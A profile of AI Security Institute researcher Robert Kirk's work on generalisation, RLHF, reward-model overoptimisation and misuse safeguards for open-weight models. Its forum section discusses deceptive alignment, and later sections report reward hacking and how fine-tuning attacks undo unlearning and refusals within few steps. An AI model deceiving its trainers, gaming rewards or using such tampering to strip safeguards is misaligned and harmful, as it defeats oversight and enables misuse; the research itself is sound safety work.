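# Robert Kirk: from a PhD at UCL DARK to the UK AI Security Institute

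## Early career and research on generalisation in reinforcement learning

Robert Kirk is a machine-learning researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI systems for serious risks. According to MATS, a training programme for AI-safety researchers, he is acting lead of the institute's alignment red-teaming sub-team, which tests whether models act against their intended goals under demanding conditions.

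Most of his research concerns how trained systems behave in situations their training did not cover. Researchers call performance in such situations generalisation, and the difference between the training situations and the later ones a distribution shift. A robot arm trained in a simulator faces a distribution shift when it has to grip real cups, as does a chatbot when users ask about events after its training data ends.

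In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes. Developers instead start large language models with pretraining, which teaches them to predict what comes next in an enormous fixed body of text. They then fine-tune the models, which means training them further to change their behaviour. Fine-tuning often uses reinforcement learning, with rewards based on human preferences.

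People who worry about harm from such models usually distinguish misuse from misalignment. Misuse is when a person uses a working model to cause harm, for instance by getting its help with a weapon. Misalignment is when the model acts against the goals its developers intended, whoever is using it. Kirk has worked on both, starting with misuse.

### From Oxford to UCL DARK

According to the homepage he kept as a doctoral student, Kirk spent four years at Somerville College, Oxford, on an integrated master's degree in mathematics and computer science. He divided his time evenly between the two subjects until the final year, when he moved towards abstract computer science. For his thesis, under Samson Abramsky, he used the programming language Idris to implement a formulation of "pebble games", which logicians use to compare structures. He then worked for two years as an engineer at Smarkets,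 an exchange for bets on sport and politics, first on Python services and for the last six months or so on infrastructure.

Kirk did his PhD in the UCL DARK lab at University College London, under Tim Rocktäschel and Edward Grefenstette. He had joined the lab by November 2021 and graduated in January 2025.

Kirk was interested in AI safety before the British government set up the institute in late 2023. On the same homepage he listed his interests as generalisation in reinforcement learning, robustness under distribution shift, and AI safety and alignment. He wrote for the Alignment Newsletter, mostly on reinforcement learning and on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained model. He also belonged to a small group of independent interpretability researchers that had formed in the AI Safety Research Program. The program ran from October 2019 to March 2020, according to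 its page *AISRP 2019*. The organisers accepted 20 of 44 applicants, who split into six teams at a workshop near Oxford, worked remotely for ten weeks and met again for a retreat near Prague.

In March 2020, Kirk's group published *What is interpretability*, which sorted interpretability methods by purpose: predicting a model's behaviour in new scenarios, gaining assurance that it has some property, persuading someone else that it does, improving its performance, and debugging it. The group included persuasion as a warning, since researchers had found that some popular methods for highlighting the parts of an image behind a model's decision might produce attractive pictures that barely depended on the model. The group advised against trusting the feeling of having understood something. They argued that a user who gains insight from a method should be able to do something with it, such as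 construct an input that makes the model behave in a particular way. In the discussion of a follow-up post, Kirk called the field "very new, pre-paradigmatic", especially where it dealt with reinforcement-learning agents.

### The survey of zero-shot generalisation

In 2021, reinforcement-learning agents were usually tested in the same environment they had trained in, such as a single Atari game. Researchers in supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples, had long tested models on data kept separate from the training data. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) cited studies in which agents did badly after a slight change to a level, or even just to the random seed that sets up the game. Kirk was the first author, with Amy Zhang and his two supervisors. The Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research published the survey in 2023.

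Zero-shot generalisation means performance in new environments with no further training or data from them. Kirk and his co-authors restricted themselves to it for practical reasons. Agents learned too slowly and too unsafely to do all their training in the real world, so they would have to be trained largely in simulation or on recorded data. Even an agent that keeps learning after deployment has to perform reasonably well from the start. Where safety checks are expensive, a model that never changes also has the advantage of needing them only once.

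To state the problem exactly, the authors started from the Markov decision process, the standard model of a reinforcement-learning task. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, and a distribution over starting states. That is enough for one level of a game. For a whole family of levels they took over an existing extension, the contextual Markov decision process, and broadened it:

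M = (S′, A, O, R, T, C, φ, p(s′|c), p(c))

The important addition is the context c, a member of the set C. It can be a seed, an identity number or a list of settings, and it determines which level the agent gets. The distribution p(c) gives the probability of each context, and p(s′|c) gives the probability of each starting state in a level with that context. S′ is the set of states within a level, A is the set of actions and O is the set of possible observations. R and T are the reward and transition functions, and φ maps a state and its context to the agent's observation, which may include the context. A context can change a level's rewards, physics, starting position or appearance, but it must stay fixed during an episode.

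A generalisation problem also specifies a set of training contexts and a set of test contexts. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected return (total reward) on the test contexts, using limited experience from the training contexts alone. The survey's running example is Procgen, a suite of arcade-style games from OpenAI. Each game is one contextual process, and each seed generates one level. The agent trains for 25 million steps on 200 fixed levels, and researchers then score it on the full range of levels the generator can produce.

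One common measure of success is the generalisation gap:

GenGap(π) = R(π, M|C_train) − R(π, M|C_test)

Here π is the policy, and the two terms are its expected returns on the training contexts and on the test contexts. For example, using invented scores out of 10, agent A averages 9 on the training levels and 6 on the full range, so its gap is 3. Agent B averages 6 and 5, a gap of 1. A plays new levels better, but someone who needs to predict reliably how an agent will do after release might reasonably choose B. Agent C, which is useless because it presses buttons at random, averages 1 on both and so has the best gap of the three, 0.

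A gap of zero between training and test scores can also mislead if the test levels are easier than the training levels, because an agent that has only memorised its training levels may then score the same on both. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommended judging agents mainly by test performance on specific kinds of problem, and using the gap only as a supplement.

They also criticised how researchers built benchmarks. Of the 55 environments they catalogued, 21 used procedural generation, in which an algorithm turns a random seed into a complete level. In a benchmark that relies on this alone, researchers control only the seed. An agent might fail on new levels because of unfamiliar layouts, opponents or colours, and researchers can't tell which without a great deal of work labelling the levels or taking the generator apart.

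In some environments, the researcher can set friction and gravity directly. In an example from the survey, the agent trains with friction between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, and with gravity between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1. Testing it with both at 0.5 shows whether it can combine values it has met only separately. Testing it with friction at 1.1 and gravity at 1.5 shows whether it can go beyond both ranges, which the authors saw no reason to expect of standard methods. Neither test is possible in an environment controlled only by seeds, where the researcher can vary only the number of training levels.

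The survey recommended keeping procedural generation, which supplies more variety than anyone could build by hand, but combining it with settings the researcher controls. One of its examples was MiniHack, a toolkit for building small worlds in the style of the dungeon game NetHack, which Mikayel Samvelyan, Kirk and eight colleagues had presented at NeurIPS in 2021. A researcher can specify as much of a task as they like in a description language and leave the rest to the generator, and the simple graphics reduce the computation needed. Three of the survey's four authors had worked on MiniHack, so they had an interest in recommending it, but the reasoning holds regardless, and they gave the same credit to Obstacle Tower, another group's environment. Researchers do not necessarily use the controls they have. According to the survey, experimenters commonly trained agents on almost the whole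 range of MiniHack seeds and held out a few for testing, which checks for little more than memorisation.

In the survey, Kirk and his co-authors argued that no method can improve generalisation across all problems. They cited the "No Free Lunch" theorem of David Wolpert and William Macready, which states roughly that no optimisation method beats another when averaged over all possible problems. Suppose that the exit is behind the red door in every training level. In one set of test levels it is still behind the red door, and in another it is always behind the blue one. An agent can't learn from the training levels which set it will face, and any change that makes it better at one set makes it worse at the other. To improve generalisation, a researcher therefore has to assume something about how the test levels relate to the training levels.

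Kirk and colleagues offered this as an analogy and did not prove it for their setting. It is also a rather weak constraint if taken literally, because real environments are not arbitrary and a method may exploit regularities that most of them share. It is useful because it makes researchers state their assumptions. Data augmentation, for example, which trains an agent on altered copies of its observations, such as ones with changed colours or added noise, works best when the researcher already knows what will vary at test time. Most of the versions Kirk and colleagues reviewed dealt only with visual changes. Researchers who use domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's settings during training, hope that the real world will fall somewhere inside the range.

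### Forum arguments and the problem of static training

During his doctorate Kirk also argued about alignment on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, in comments collected as *All of RobertKirk's Comments + Replies*. Much of what he wrote there resembles the survey in asking which settings a general claim about training holds in. When the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger discussed whether training is path-dependent, meaning that small early differences lead to very different final models, Kirk thought the answer probably varied between training processes. He mentioned reinforcement-learning papers in which changing the random seed was enough to change the result, and Hubinger agreed.

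They disagreed for longer about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training only because doing so serves some other goal. Hubinger thought that a preference for simplicity could favour such models, because a model with the intended goal must carry a full specification of it in its weights, whereas a deceptive one can carry any simple goal and work out what its trainers want as it goes along. Kirk objected that having to work this out again at every decision should also count against the deceptive model. Hubinger answered that any capable model needs to know such facts about the world anyway. After talking it through with him, Kirk wrote that he now agreed, but only for the case where path-dependence is low and simplicity is the only consideration.

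Kirk also disagreed with the researcher Tomek Korbak, who had criticised reinforcement learning for narrowing the range of a language model's outputs. Kirk replied that if one answer is the best, there is nothing wrong with a model always giving it, and that anyone who values diversity should include it in the training objective. Korbak attributed the disagreement to whether one wants a language model to make decisions or to model human text. Kirk later ran experiments to measure how reinforcement learning from human feedback affects output diversity.

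He took the argument about distribution shift to language models in *Causal confusion as an argument against the scaling hypothesis*, a joint post of June 2022. Many researchers then expected that pretraining ever larger models on ever more text might lead to human-level AI. Kirk and his co-author doubted that a model trained only on a fixed set of data would learn what causes what. In their example, a man wears shorts and buys ice cream when the sun is out. On sunny days when he wears shorts he buys ice cream 90% of the time, and on dull days when he wears shorts, 25%. A model that sees the shorts and the ice cream but never the weather can learn only the average:

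P(ice cream | shorts) = 0.90 × s + 0.25 × (1 − s)

where s is the share of his shorts-wearing days that are sunny. If s was 0.8 in the training data (an invented figure), the model will predict 77%. Move it somewhere with s at 0.2 and the right answer is 38%. Adding data from the new place only shifts the average, unless the data carry a label for where each example came from. The error gets worse once the model acts instead of predicting, because a system that wants to sell ice cream might start recommending shorts.

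One reader objected that the training text is full of people explaining causes, so a model could pick up causal knowledge by reading, much as people learn science from books. The reply was that this was plausible but that the knowledge was unlikely to be robust. Another reader suggested that a neural network could infer the missing variable. Kirk answered that it could form a hypothesis about the variable but could never confirm it without labels or the chance to intervene. That is right when the variable leaves no trace in the data. It is less convincing for text, because the wording of a passage often reveals its source, and a third reader suggested that a model might learn to recognise text from Reddit this way.

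The authors thought causal confusion was more likely to stop models from reasoning with human concepts than to stop them from becoming highly competent. They left open whether fine-tuning would remove the confusion or just teach the model new unreliable correlations, and called for experiments to find out.

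## Research on how fine-tuning changes language models

By 2023 Kirk had turned from game-playing agents to language models and was studying how fine-tuning changes them, a question the post on causal confusion had left open. Three of his papers appeared in October and November of that year. According to MATS, his PhD was on generalisation in both language-model fine-tuning and reinforcement-learning agents.

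### The three stages of RLHF

Most of these papers are about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to make ChatGPT. RLHF suits tasks where people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one. Developers first train a pretrained model to reproduce good example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning.

Next they collect people's choices between pairs of answers and train a separate reward model to give the preferred answer a higher score. They usually assume that the chance of someone preferring answer y₀ to answer y₁, given the prompt x, depends only on the difference between the two scores:

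P(y₀ preferred to y₁) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₀)))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%.

The last stage is reinforcement learning. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. Developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the supervised model:

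reward = R(x, y) − β × log[π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)]

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model being trained gives answer y, π_SFT(y|x) is the same probability for the supervised model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the model's answers, the logarithm is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If β is 0.05, the penalty for an answer that has become ten times as likely is about 0.12 points.

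### Generalisation against diversity

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) examines what the later stages of fine-tuning add to the first. Kirk led the project, designed and ran most of the experiments, and wrote much of the paper. He did part of the work during an internship at Meta. Roberta Raileanu, a researcher at Meta, advised on the project's direction and experiments.

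The team compared supervised models with RLHF models, mostly using Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. They also tested best-of-16, in which the supervised model writes 16 answers and the reward model picks one. This method uses the reward model without reinforcement learning, so it helps show whether a difference comes from the reward model or the reinforcement learning.

One task was summarising Reddit posts. The training data had about 120,000 posts with summaries and 64,000 human comparisons, and the shifted test set was made up of news articles. The other task was following instructions, for which the team used models that another group had trained. The two shifted test sets for this task were AlpacaEval, which mixes instructions from public datasets, and a new set of instructions with several steps, such as describing the history of the Cold War, how it ended and why it mattered.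 GPT-4 compared each answer with a reference answer, and a model's score was the share of comparisons it won.

RLHF beat supervised fine-tuning on every test set. It is less clear whether RLHF generalised better, meaning that its performance fell less when the inputs changed. All three methods lost about the same amount of performance on news articles. The generalisation gaps were also similar on AlpacaEval, although RLHF's win rate in direct comparisons with the supervised model rose by about 3.5%. RLHF generalised much better only on the multi-step instructions. The abstract's claim that RLHF generalises better as the shift grows therefore relies heavily on one test set, and the results are mixed according to the paper's own discussion.

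The news result also depends on who judges the summaries. As a check, people rated summaries of 25 inputs from each summarisation test set. On the news articles, GPT-4 preferred the RLHF model's summary to the reference 24% of the time and the supervised model's 8% of the time, but the human raters put both models at 30%. The sample is too small to overturn the finding, but the disagreement is a reason not to rely on it.

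The loss of diversity was much larger. For each of 500 posts the team sampled 16 summaries and measured how much they differed from one another. They then took one summary from each post and measured how much those differed, to find out whether a model writes much the same thing whatever the input. They used three measures: the number of distinct word sequences, the difference in meaning according to a model that turns sentences into vectors, and how often summaries contradicted rather than implied one another. The paper gives exact figures for models based on OPT, an older Meta family. These are for the largest, with 6.7 billion parameters (higher means more diverse):

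| Measure | Same post, supervised | Same post, RLHF | Different posts, supervised | Different posts, RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Meaning | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Logic | 0.06 | −1.54 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

Given the same post, the RLHF model wrote nearly the same summary every time. Kirk and his co-authors also reported what they believed was the first rigorous demonstration that RLHF makes a model's outputs more alike across different inputs. The evidence for this is weaker, because the effect was small in LLaMA and, in the OPT models, was clear at 125 million parameters (0.63 against 0.73 for diversity of meaning) but gone by 6.7 billion.

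A stronger penalty for drifting from the supervised model, which had kept its diversity, made the summaries worse and even less diverse, although this was the obvious remedy. These findings apply to short summaries. Early tests on the instruction-following models showed no meaningful difference in diversity, perhaps because the measures suit short texts.

In slides for their 2024 ICLR talk, Kirk and colleagues answered the question of which method to use with "It depends!" RLHF suits a chatbot, which has to handle many unfamiliar requests, while supervised fine-tuning may work better for generating stories or test prompts to probe another model. Kirk had argued against Korbak that a model that always gives the best answer is doing nothing wrong. The diversity measures can't settle that dispute because they treat losing a bad summary the same as losing a good one.

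### Later explanations of the diversity loss

Researchers had already disagreed about whether RLHF was to blame. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a post from the AI company Conjecture, reported that an OpenAI model trained with supervised fine-tuning was more prone to overconfident, repetitive output than its RLHF successor. The two results may be compatible, since *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* found that the supervised and reward-based stages differ in how they affect the diversity of a model's predictions for the next token (a word or part of one) and the diversity of its finished outputs.

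A more radical explanation came from GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL Regularized RL is designed to mode collapse*. They argued that the loss of diversity is the correct solution to the objective developers write down, so a better training algorithm would not cure it. The mathematics is short. The policy that maximises reward minus the penalty is

π*(y|x) ∝ π_SFT(y|x) × exp(R(x, y) / β)

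If two answers start out equally likely and the reward model scores one a single point higher, then with β at 0.05 that answer ends up e²⁰ times as likely as the other, or about 485 million times. Answers with equal scores keep their original proportions, so any variety that remains is among answers the reward model scores the same.

I find this convincing as an account of where training is heading, but it doesn't explain everything in the 2023 study.

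Kirk's team found that a larger β made a model's outputs less varied. The formula implies the opposite, since a larger β should keep the model closer to its supervised version, which is normally more varied. Their training may have stopped well short of the optimum, which could explain the result.

Other researchers have since designed training that rewards variety as well as quality, in papers including *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) and *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026). *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) examines the loss of variety in reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check, which, unlike the original setting, needs no model of human preferences.

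*Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) proved an error bound inversely proportional to the square root of the number of training examples, so four times the data halves it. The paper presented this as support for the good generalisation seen in experiments. The proof assumes a simple linear reward model, and bounds of this type usually cover new examples of the same kind as the training data, whereas Kirk's team had tested different kinds.

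### Reward models and overoptimisation

A reward model learns from a limited set of comparisons, so it makes mistakes, and reinforcement learning tends to exploit them. If the reward model slightly overrates long answers, for instance, the language model will drift towards writing them. In what researchers call overoptimisation, the language model's score keeps rising while people's opinion of its output levels off and then falls.

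*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested replacing the single reward model with five. Kirk worked on the paper with Thomas Coste (the first author), Usman Anwar and David Krueger, all three at Cambridge. They borrowed a set-up from OpenAI researchers in which a large "gold" reward model stands in for the human judges. The gold model labels the comparisons, and much smaller reward models learn from those labels. The team could then use the gold model to check whether the output had really improved. Because human annotators often disagree, they also ran a version with a quarter of the labels flipped.

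The five reward models had the same training data and differed only in their random seeds. The team combined their scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose answer A gets 2, 2, 2, 2 and 9, and answer B gets 3 from all five. A has the higher mean, 3.4 to 3, because of a single outlier that is probably a mistake. B has the higher lowest score, 3 to 2. Subtracting half the variance from the mean also puts B ahead, since A falls to about −0.5 and B stays at 3.

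With best-of-n sampling, which picks the highest-scoring of up to 12,500 answers, the two cautious rules eliminated overoptimisation, but taking the mean still led to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy. All three rules improved the final gold score, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With PPO, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2 to prevent overoptimisation, which reduced performance.

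Running five reward models takes more compute than running one. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reported similar gold scores from one shared model with three separate scoring layers. More fundamentally, models with the same data and the same pretrained base can make the same mistake, and then combining their scores will not reveal it, whatever the method. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues concluded in 2024 that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking", as their title puts it.

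Coste and colleagues had collected their comparisons once, at the start, and asked whether ensembles would help as much when developers keep collecting new comparisons. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied that case in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. By then Kirk was at the institute, and Lorenz Wolf of UCL was the first author. They ran four rounds, each time collecting comparisons of the latest model's answers, training a new reward model and optimising against it. Repetition should help because a reward model trained only on early answers later has to score text unlike its training data. Tang, Chen and He (2026) have since built this mismatch into a theory of RLHF in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*.

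Overoptimisation shrank from round to round. A first-round model pushed far from its starting point ended with a negative gold score, while later models pushed equally far kept positive scores. The gains flattened after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth with every method the team tried. Pooling the comparisons from every round worked best, as did restarting each round from the supervised model. Restarting helped because a model that had already learned to exploit a faulty reward model was hard to repair.

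Ensembles, which averaged the reward models from successive rounds, had mixed results. They did no better than the newest reward model when the models had 70 million parameters, but came close to the results from pooling the data at 160 million. These models are tiny by current standards, and a gold model judges more consistently than a group of people.

Some alignment researchers would rather not train models on human judgements, because this rewards output that merely looks good. During his doctorate, Kirk argued on a forum with someone who had suggested giving models formally specified goals instead. He replied that nobody knows how to write down goals that include most of what people care about, and that goals that leave it out aren't much use. He also argued that people would choose among goals by looking at the results, which would still reward looking good, though less strongly. He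 added that weakening the link to human judgement might make it harder to get models to do what people want. Training on checkable answers has since shown that narrow formal goals can be very useful for improving models' mathematics and programming, but this does not answer Kirk's objection, which was about alignment.

### What fine-tuning does inside a model

When a fine-tuned model stops doing something, it may have lost the ability or may only have stopped using it. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) tried to distinguish these cases in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. Samyak Jain, Kirk and Ekdeep Singh Lubana were joint first authors. Lubana, then at the University of Michigan and Harvard, conceived the project. Jain led the experiments, and Krueger was the main senior adviser.

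Nobody has a full list of what a large language model can do, so it is hard to establish that one has lost an ability. The team therefore used small models whose abilities they knew. They made some with Tracr, a tool that converts a program directly into a model's weights, and trained others on strings of letters generated by an artificial grammar.

In the main experiment, a model learned to count letters during pretraining. In some versions, the letter was almost always a. The team then fine-tuned the model to count b's, using strings that often or always contained exactly one more b than a. A model can find the number of b's in such a string by counting the a's and adding one. The team called such a small addition a wrapper, meaning a thin layer of new processing on top of the old ability, which still runs.

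Several kinds of evidence supported this. Deleting just 5 to 15 neurons restored the model's ability to count a's and damaged its ability to count b's. A simple classifier could still read the number of a's from the model's internal activations. When the team fine-tuned models back towards the original task, the old skill returned in 100 to 3,000 training steps, depending on the pretraining data. A model that had never learned the skill needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights). Fine-tuning with a higher learning rate could change the underlying computation, particularly when the data offered no shortcut.

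Kirk proposed and ran the test on more realistic models, which wrote short children's stories. He fine-tuned them to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. After one version of the initial fine-tuning, 12% of stories had a twist, the same as for a comparison model whose pretraining data contained no twists. Thirty steps of retraining raised the figure to 56% for the fine-tuned model and 31% for the comparison model. Nearly all the published percentages are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests small samples, but the training curves show the same pattern.

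Developers commonly fine-tune models to refuse dangerous requests. If refusal is also a wrapper around the model's abilities, the dangerous ability remains, and a customer who fine-tunes the model for an unrelated purpose could accidentally remove the refusals. Experiments on counting and children's stories can't establish that this is true of large models, though the paper cites similar results from other groups in more realistic settings. Kirk returned to the problem in his later work on unlearning and tampering.

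Steering vectors change a model's behaviour without retraining it. Researchers run a model on pairs of opposite answers, such as a flattering one and an honest one, average the differences between its internal activations, and add that average to the activations when the model runs. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, with Kirk as last author, tested the method on 40 datasets and two chat models. Earlier researchers had mostly reported average effects, but this team found that the effect varied widely between individual inputs. For several behaviours, the vector shifted the model's behaviour in the wrong direction on almost half the inputs. How well some vectors worked depended on whether the desired answer was labelled A or B, even though the team had balanced the labels. Vectors usually carried over to new prompts, but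 with a weaker effect on average, and they carried over best when the unsteered model already behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a limitation because steering is meant to produce behaviour a model doesn't normally show. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) identifies two warning signs that researchers can check in advance: the differences from individual pairs point in inconsistent directions, or the activations for the two kinds of answer overlap.

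## Work on safeguards against misuse

The UK AI Security Institute opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It took its present name on 14 February 2025, according to a note on *Why I joined AISI*, an essay by its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving. Its purpose, according to its *Our Research Agenda*, is to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. The government set it up as a research body with no power to demand a company's model or block a release, so it has relied on developers' cooperation to test models before launch. According to *Reflections on AISI*, an insider's account, the institute can concentrate on breaking developers' defences where these already exist and developers agree on what they are defending against, as with biological misuse.

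Kirk's papers from 2025 onward list the institute as his affiliation. One is from February 2025, the month after he finished his PhD, but its author list uses the institute's new name, so the list may come from a later revision. He worked on misuse with Xander Davies, who leads the red-teaming group, which attacks safeguards to find their weaknesses. Davies is a doctoral student of Yarin Gal at Oxford, according to MATS's *Xander Davies*. Gal, who also works with the institute, and Stephen Casper of MIT co-authored most of the work below.

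### Why open-weight models are the hard case

When a company keeps a model on its own servers, it can filter requests and answers, ban users and withdraw the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, switch off the filters and retrain it. A safeguard for such a model has to be built into the weights and keep working however people modify them.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026), whose 22 authors include Kirk, contrasts two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o after outsiders found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month. People have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards.

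### Testing models by tampering with them

Most safety testers look for prompts that make a model misbehave. They can never try every prompt, so the model may be capable of worse behaviour than they find. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), Che, Casper and colleagues argued that testers should also modify the model itself. Kirk was the third author.

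The team took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, and applied eight methods of unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge. The target was biology that might help someone make a weapon. Counting several versions from each method and one model from another group, they had 65 models. They measured the remaining knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option questions that experts wrote as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and scored each method as follows:

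score = [(H_before − H_after) − (G_before − G_after)] / (H_before − chance)

The unlearning score is the drop in accuracy on WMDP-Bio (H) minus the drop in a weighted average of three general benchmarks (G), divided by the difference between the original H and chance, which is 0.25. Perfect unlearning scores 1. The best method, representation rerouting, cut H from 0.70 to 0.26 and G by only 0.01, so it scored (0.44 − 0.01) / 0.45, or 0.96.

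The team then ran five attacks that changed only the prompt and six that changed the model's weights or internal activations. Against representation rerouting, the best prompt attack raised accuracy from 0.26 to 0.28, and the best tampering attack raised it to 0.66. A tester using only prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. Every method that left the model useful could be undone within 16 steps of fine-tuning (a step is one update to the weights), using 128 examples or fewer. For six of the eight methods, a single step restored more than 25 percentage points of accuracy. One method, TAR, mostly resisted tampering, but its models could barely write fluent text.

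Tampering is also informative about closed models, whose users can't alter the weights. Fine-tuning did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. It did at least as well as the institute's own prompt attacks, which were kept secret from most of the authors, on 60 of them. A developer can therefore use fine-tuning to make a cautious estimate of what a future prompt might extract. However, all 65 models descend from the same original, so the pattern may not hold as well for other models.

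### Why unlearning tests are inconclusive

Fine-tuning a model on biology can also teach it biology, in which case a recovery in its score wouldn't prove that unlearning had failed. Feng, Xu and colleagues examined this problem in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025). Researchers at Carnegie Mellon led the work, with Kirk, Davies and Gal as co-authors.

One experiment used TOFU, a popular unlearning dataset about invented authors, and Phi-1.5, a model released before the dataset was written. After fine-tuning on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions from a version of TOFU, Phi-1.5 answered held-out questions more accurately. It had no earlier knowledge of these invented people to recover, so it must have learned patterns in how the questions were written.

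Prompts can also carry information. A well-known attack searches for a string of 100 tokens that draws out suppressed answers when placed before any question. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, the string can hold roughly 100 × log₂(32,000), or 1,500 bits. The team estimates that encoding enough answers to reach the attack's 55% accuracy on about 1,300 questions takes 1,300 × 2 × 0.55, or 1,430 bits, so the string could in principle hold them. But the attackers optimised it on fewer than ten questions, and it is hard to see how it could have acquired the answers to the rest. The test therefore can't rule out that the string supplied new information, but the calculation is weak evidence that it did.

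The format of the answers also made a large difference. After the same kind of attack, an unlearned model scored 53.9% when the team graded the letter, A to D, that it gave the highest probability, but 26.3% when they graded the text it wrote. Even the ranking of unlearning methods changed with the format. Feng and colleagues concluded that current tests can overstate or understate how well unlearning worked. They recommended limiting how much information a test adds to the model and testing models in the ways people will actually use them.

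Pal (2025), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, likewise found that multiple-choice scores often overstate success. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reported that there was still no unified standard. The ideal comparison is with a model trained from scratch without the unwanted material, but this is too expensive for large models.

### Deep Ignorance

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained such models at a smaller scale to test whether a model that had never learned something would be harder to tamper with. The institute worked on the project with Oxford and EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. Kyle O'Brien led the filtering and training, and Casper led the attacks. Kirk was one of five people who gave technical, logistical and writing support.

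The filter first searched the training documents for terms from a list drawn from 24,453 biology documents, and approved over 90% of them without further review. A small classifier then selected which of the rest to remove. The two stages together used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. In a stricter version, the team dropped the classifier and removed every document the keyword list flagged, about 8% of the pretraining documents, many of them harmless. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on the filtered and unfiltered data.

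The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general benchmarks, but much worse on hazardous biology. They resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of biology papers, over ten times what the best defences added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text restored the hazardous knowledge in models with those defences, but not in the filtered models.

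This also helps with the problem Feng and colleagues raised. If 10,000 steps are not enough to teach the subject to a model that never learned it, then models that recover within 16 steps had probably retained the knowledge. The support is only indirect, because the comparison is between different models, but it fits the earlier finding by Kirk and others that fine-tuning tends to leave old abilities intact. O'Brien and colleagues quoted that study at the start of their paper.

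Filtering does not stop a model from using information supplied in the prompt. When the team included the relevant abstract, the filtered models answered questions about it well. Circuit-breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal processing of a harmful topic, prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied documents together. However, an attacker who already has the right documents may not gain much from the model. Filtering also seems to work for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies such as toxicity, which other groups had failed to remove this way. The team also tried training on deliberately false biology, but this brought no clear benefit.

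It is doubtful that 10,000 steps is enough. The attack took 17 hours on two graphics processors, and anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. Data may be the real obstacle, according to the paper, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. That seems plausible for secret or specialised knowledge, but less so for anything in published papers. Casper and colleagues later wrote that it is unclear whether tamper resistance can impose a meaningful barrier. They also noted that OpenAI had found one version of filtering ineffective on gpt-oss, so the result may depend on the details.

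The UK AI Security Institute's safeguards researchers were still fairly optimistic. In *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, they named training-data curation and audits with full access to the model as two of the most important techniques.

### Sixteen open problems

Casper and colleagues describe the problems researchers still need to solve, covering only technical measures that users of an open-weight model can't trivially switch off.

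| Stage | Open problems |
|---|---|
| Training data | Which harms does filtering prevent? How can it scale to more languages, media and data? Can dangerous abilities emerge from harmless data? |
| Training methods | How can unlearning survive tampering? Can developers implant false beliefs about dangerous procedures without side effects? Can a model resist using harmful information it looks up? |
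| Tampering tests | What should a standard test include? Which modifications reveal the worst case? How can testers find the attacks and defences that matter without trying everything? How can they cover thousands of models? |
| Staged release | If a developer keeps part of a model on its servers, can attackers reconstruct that part? Can such a split be fast and cheap? Are encryption or locking a model to particular hardware practical? |
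| Tracing models | Can a watermark survive modification? How can researchers trace which models descend from which? Can developers prove how they trained a model at a reasonable cost? |

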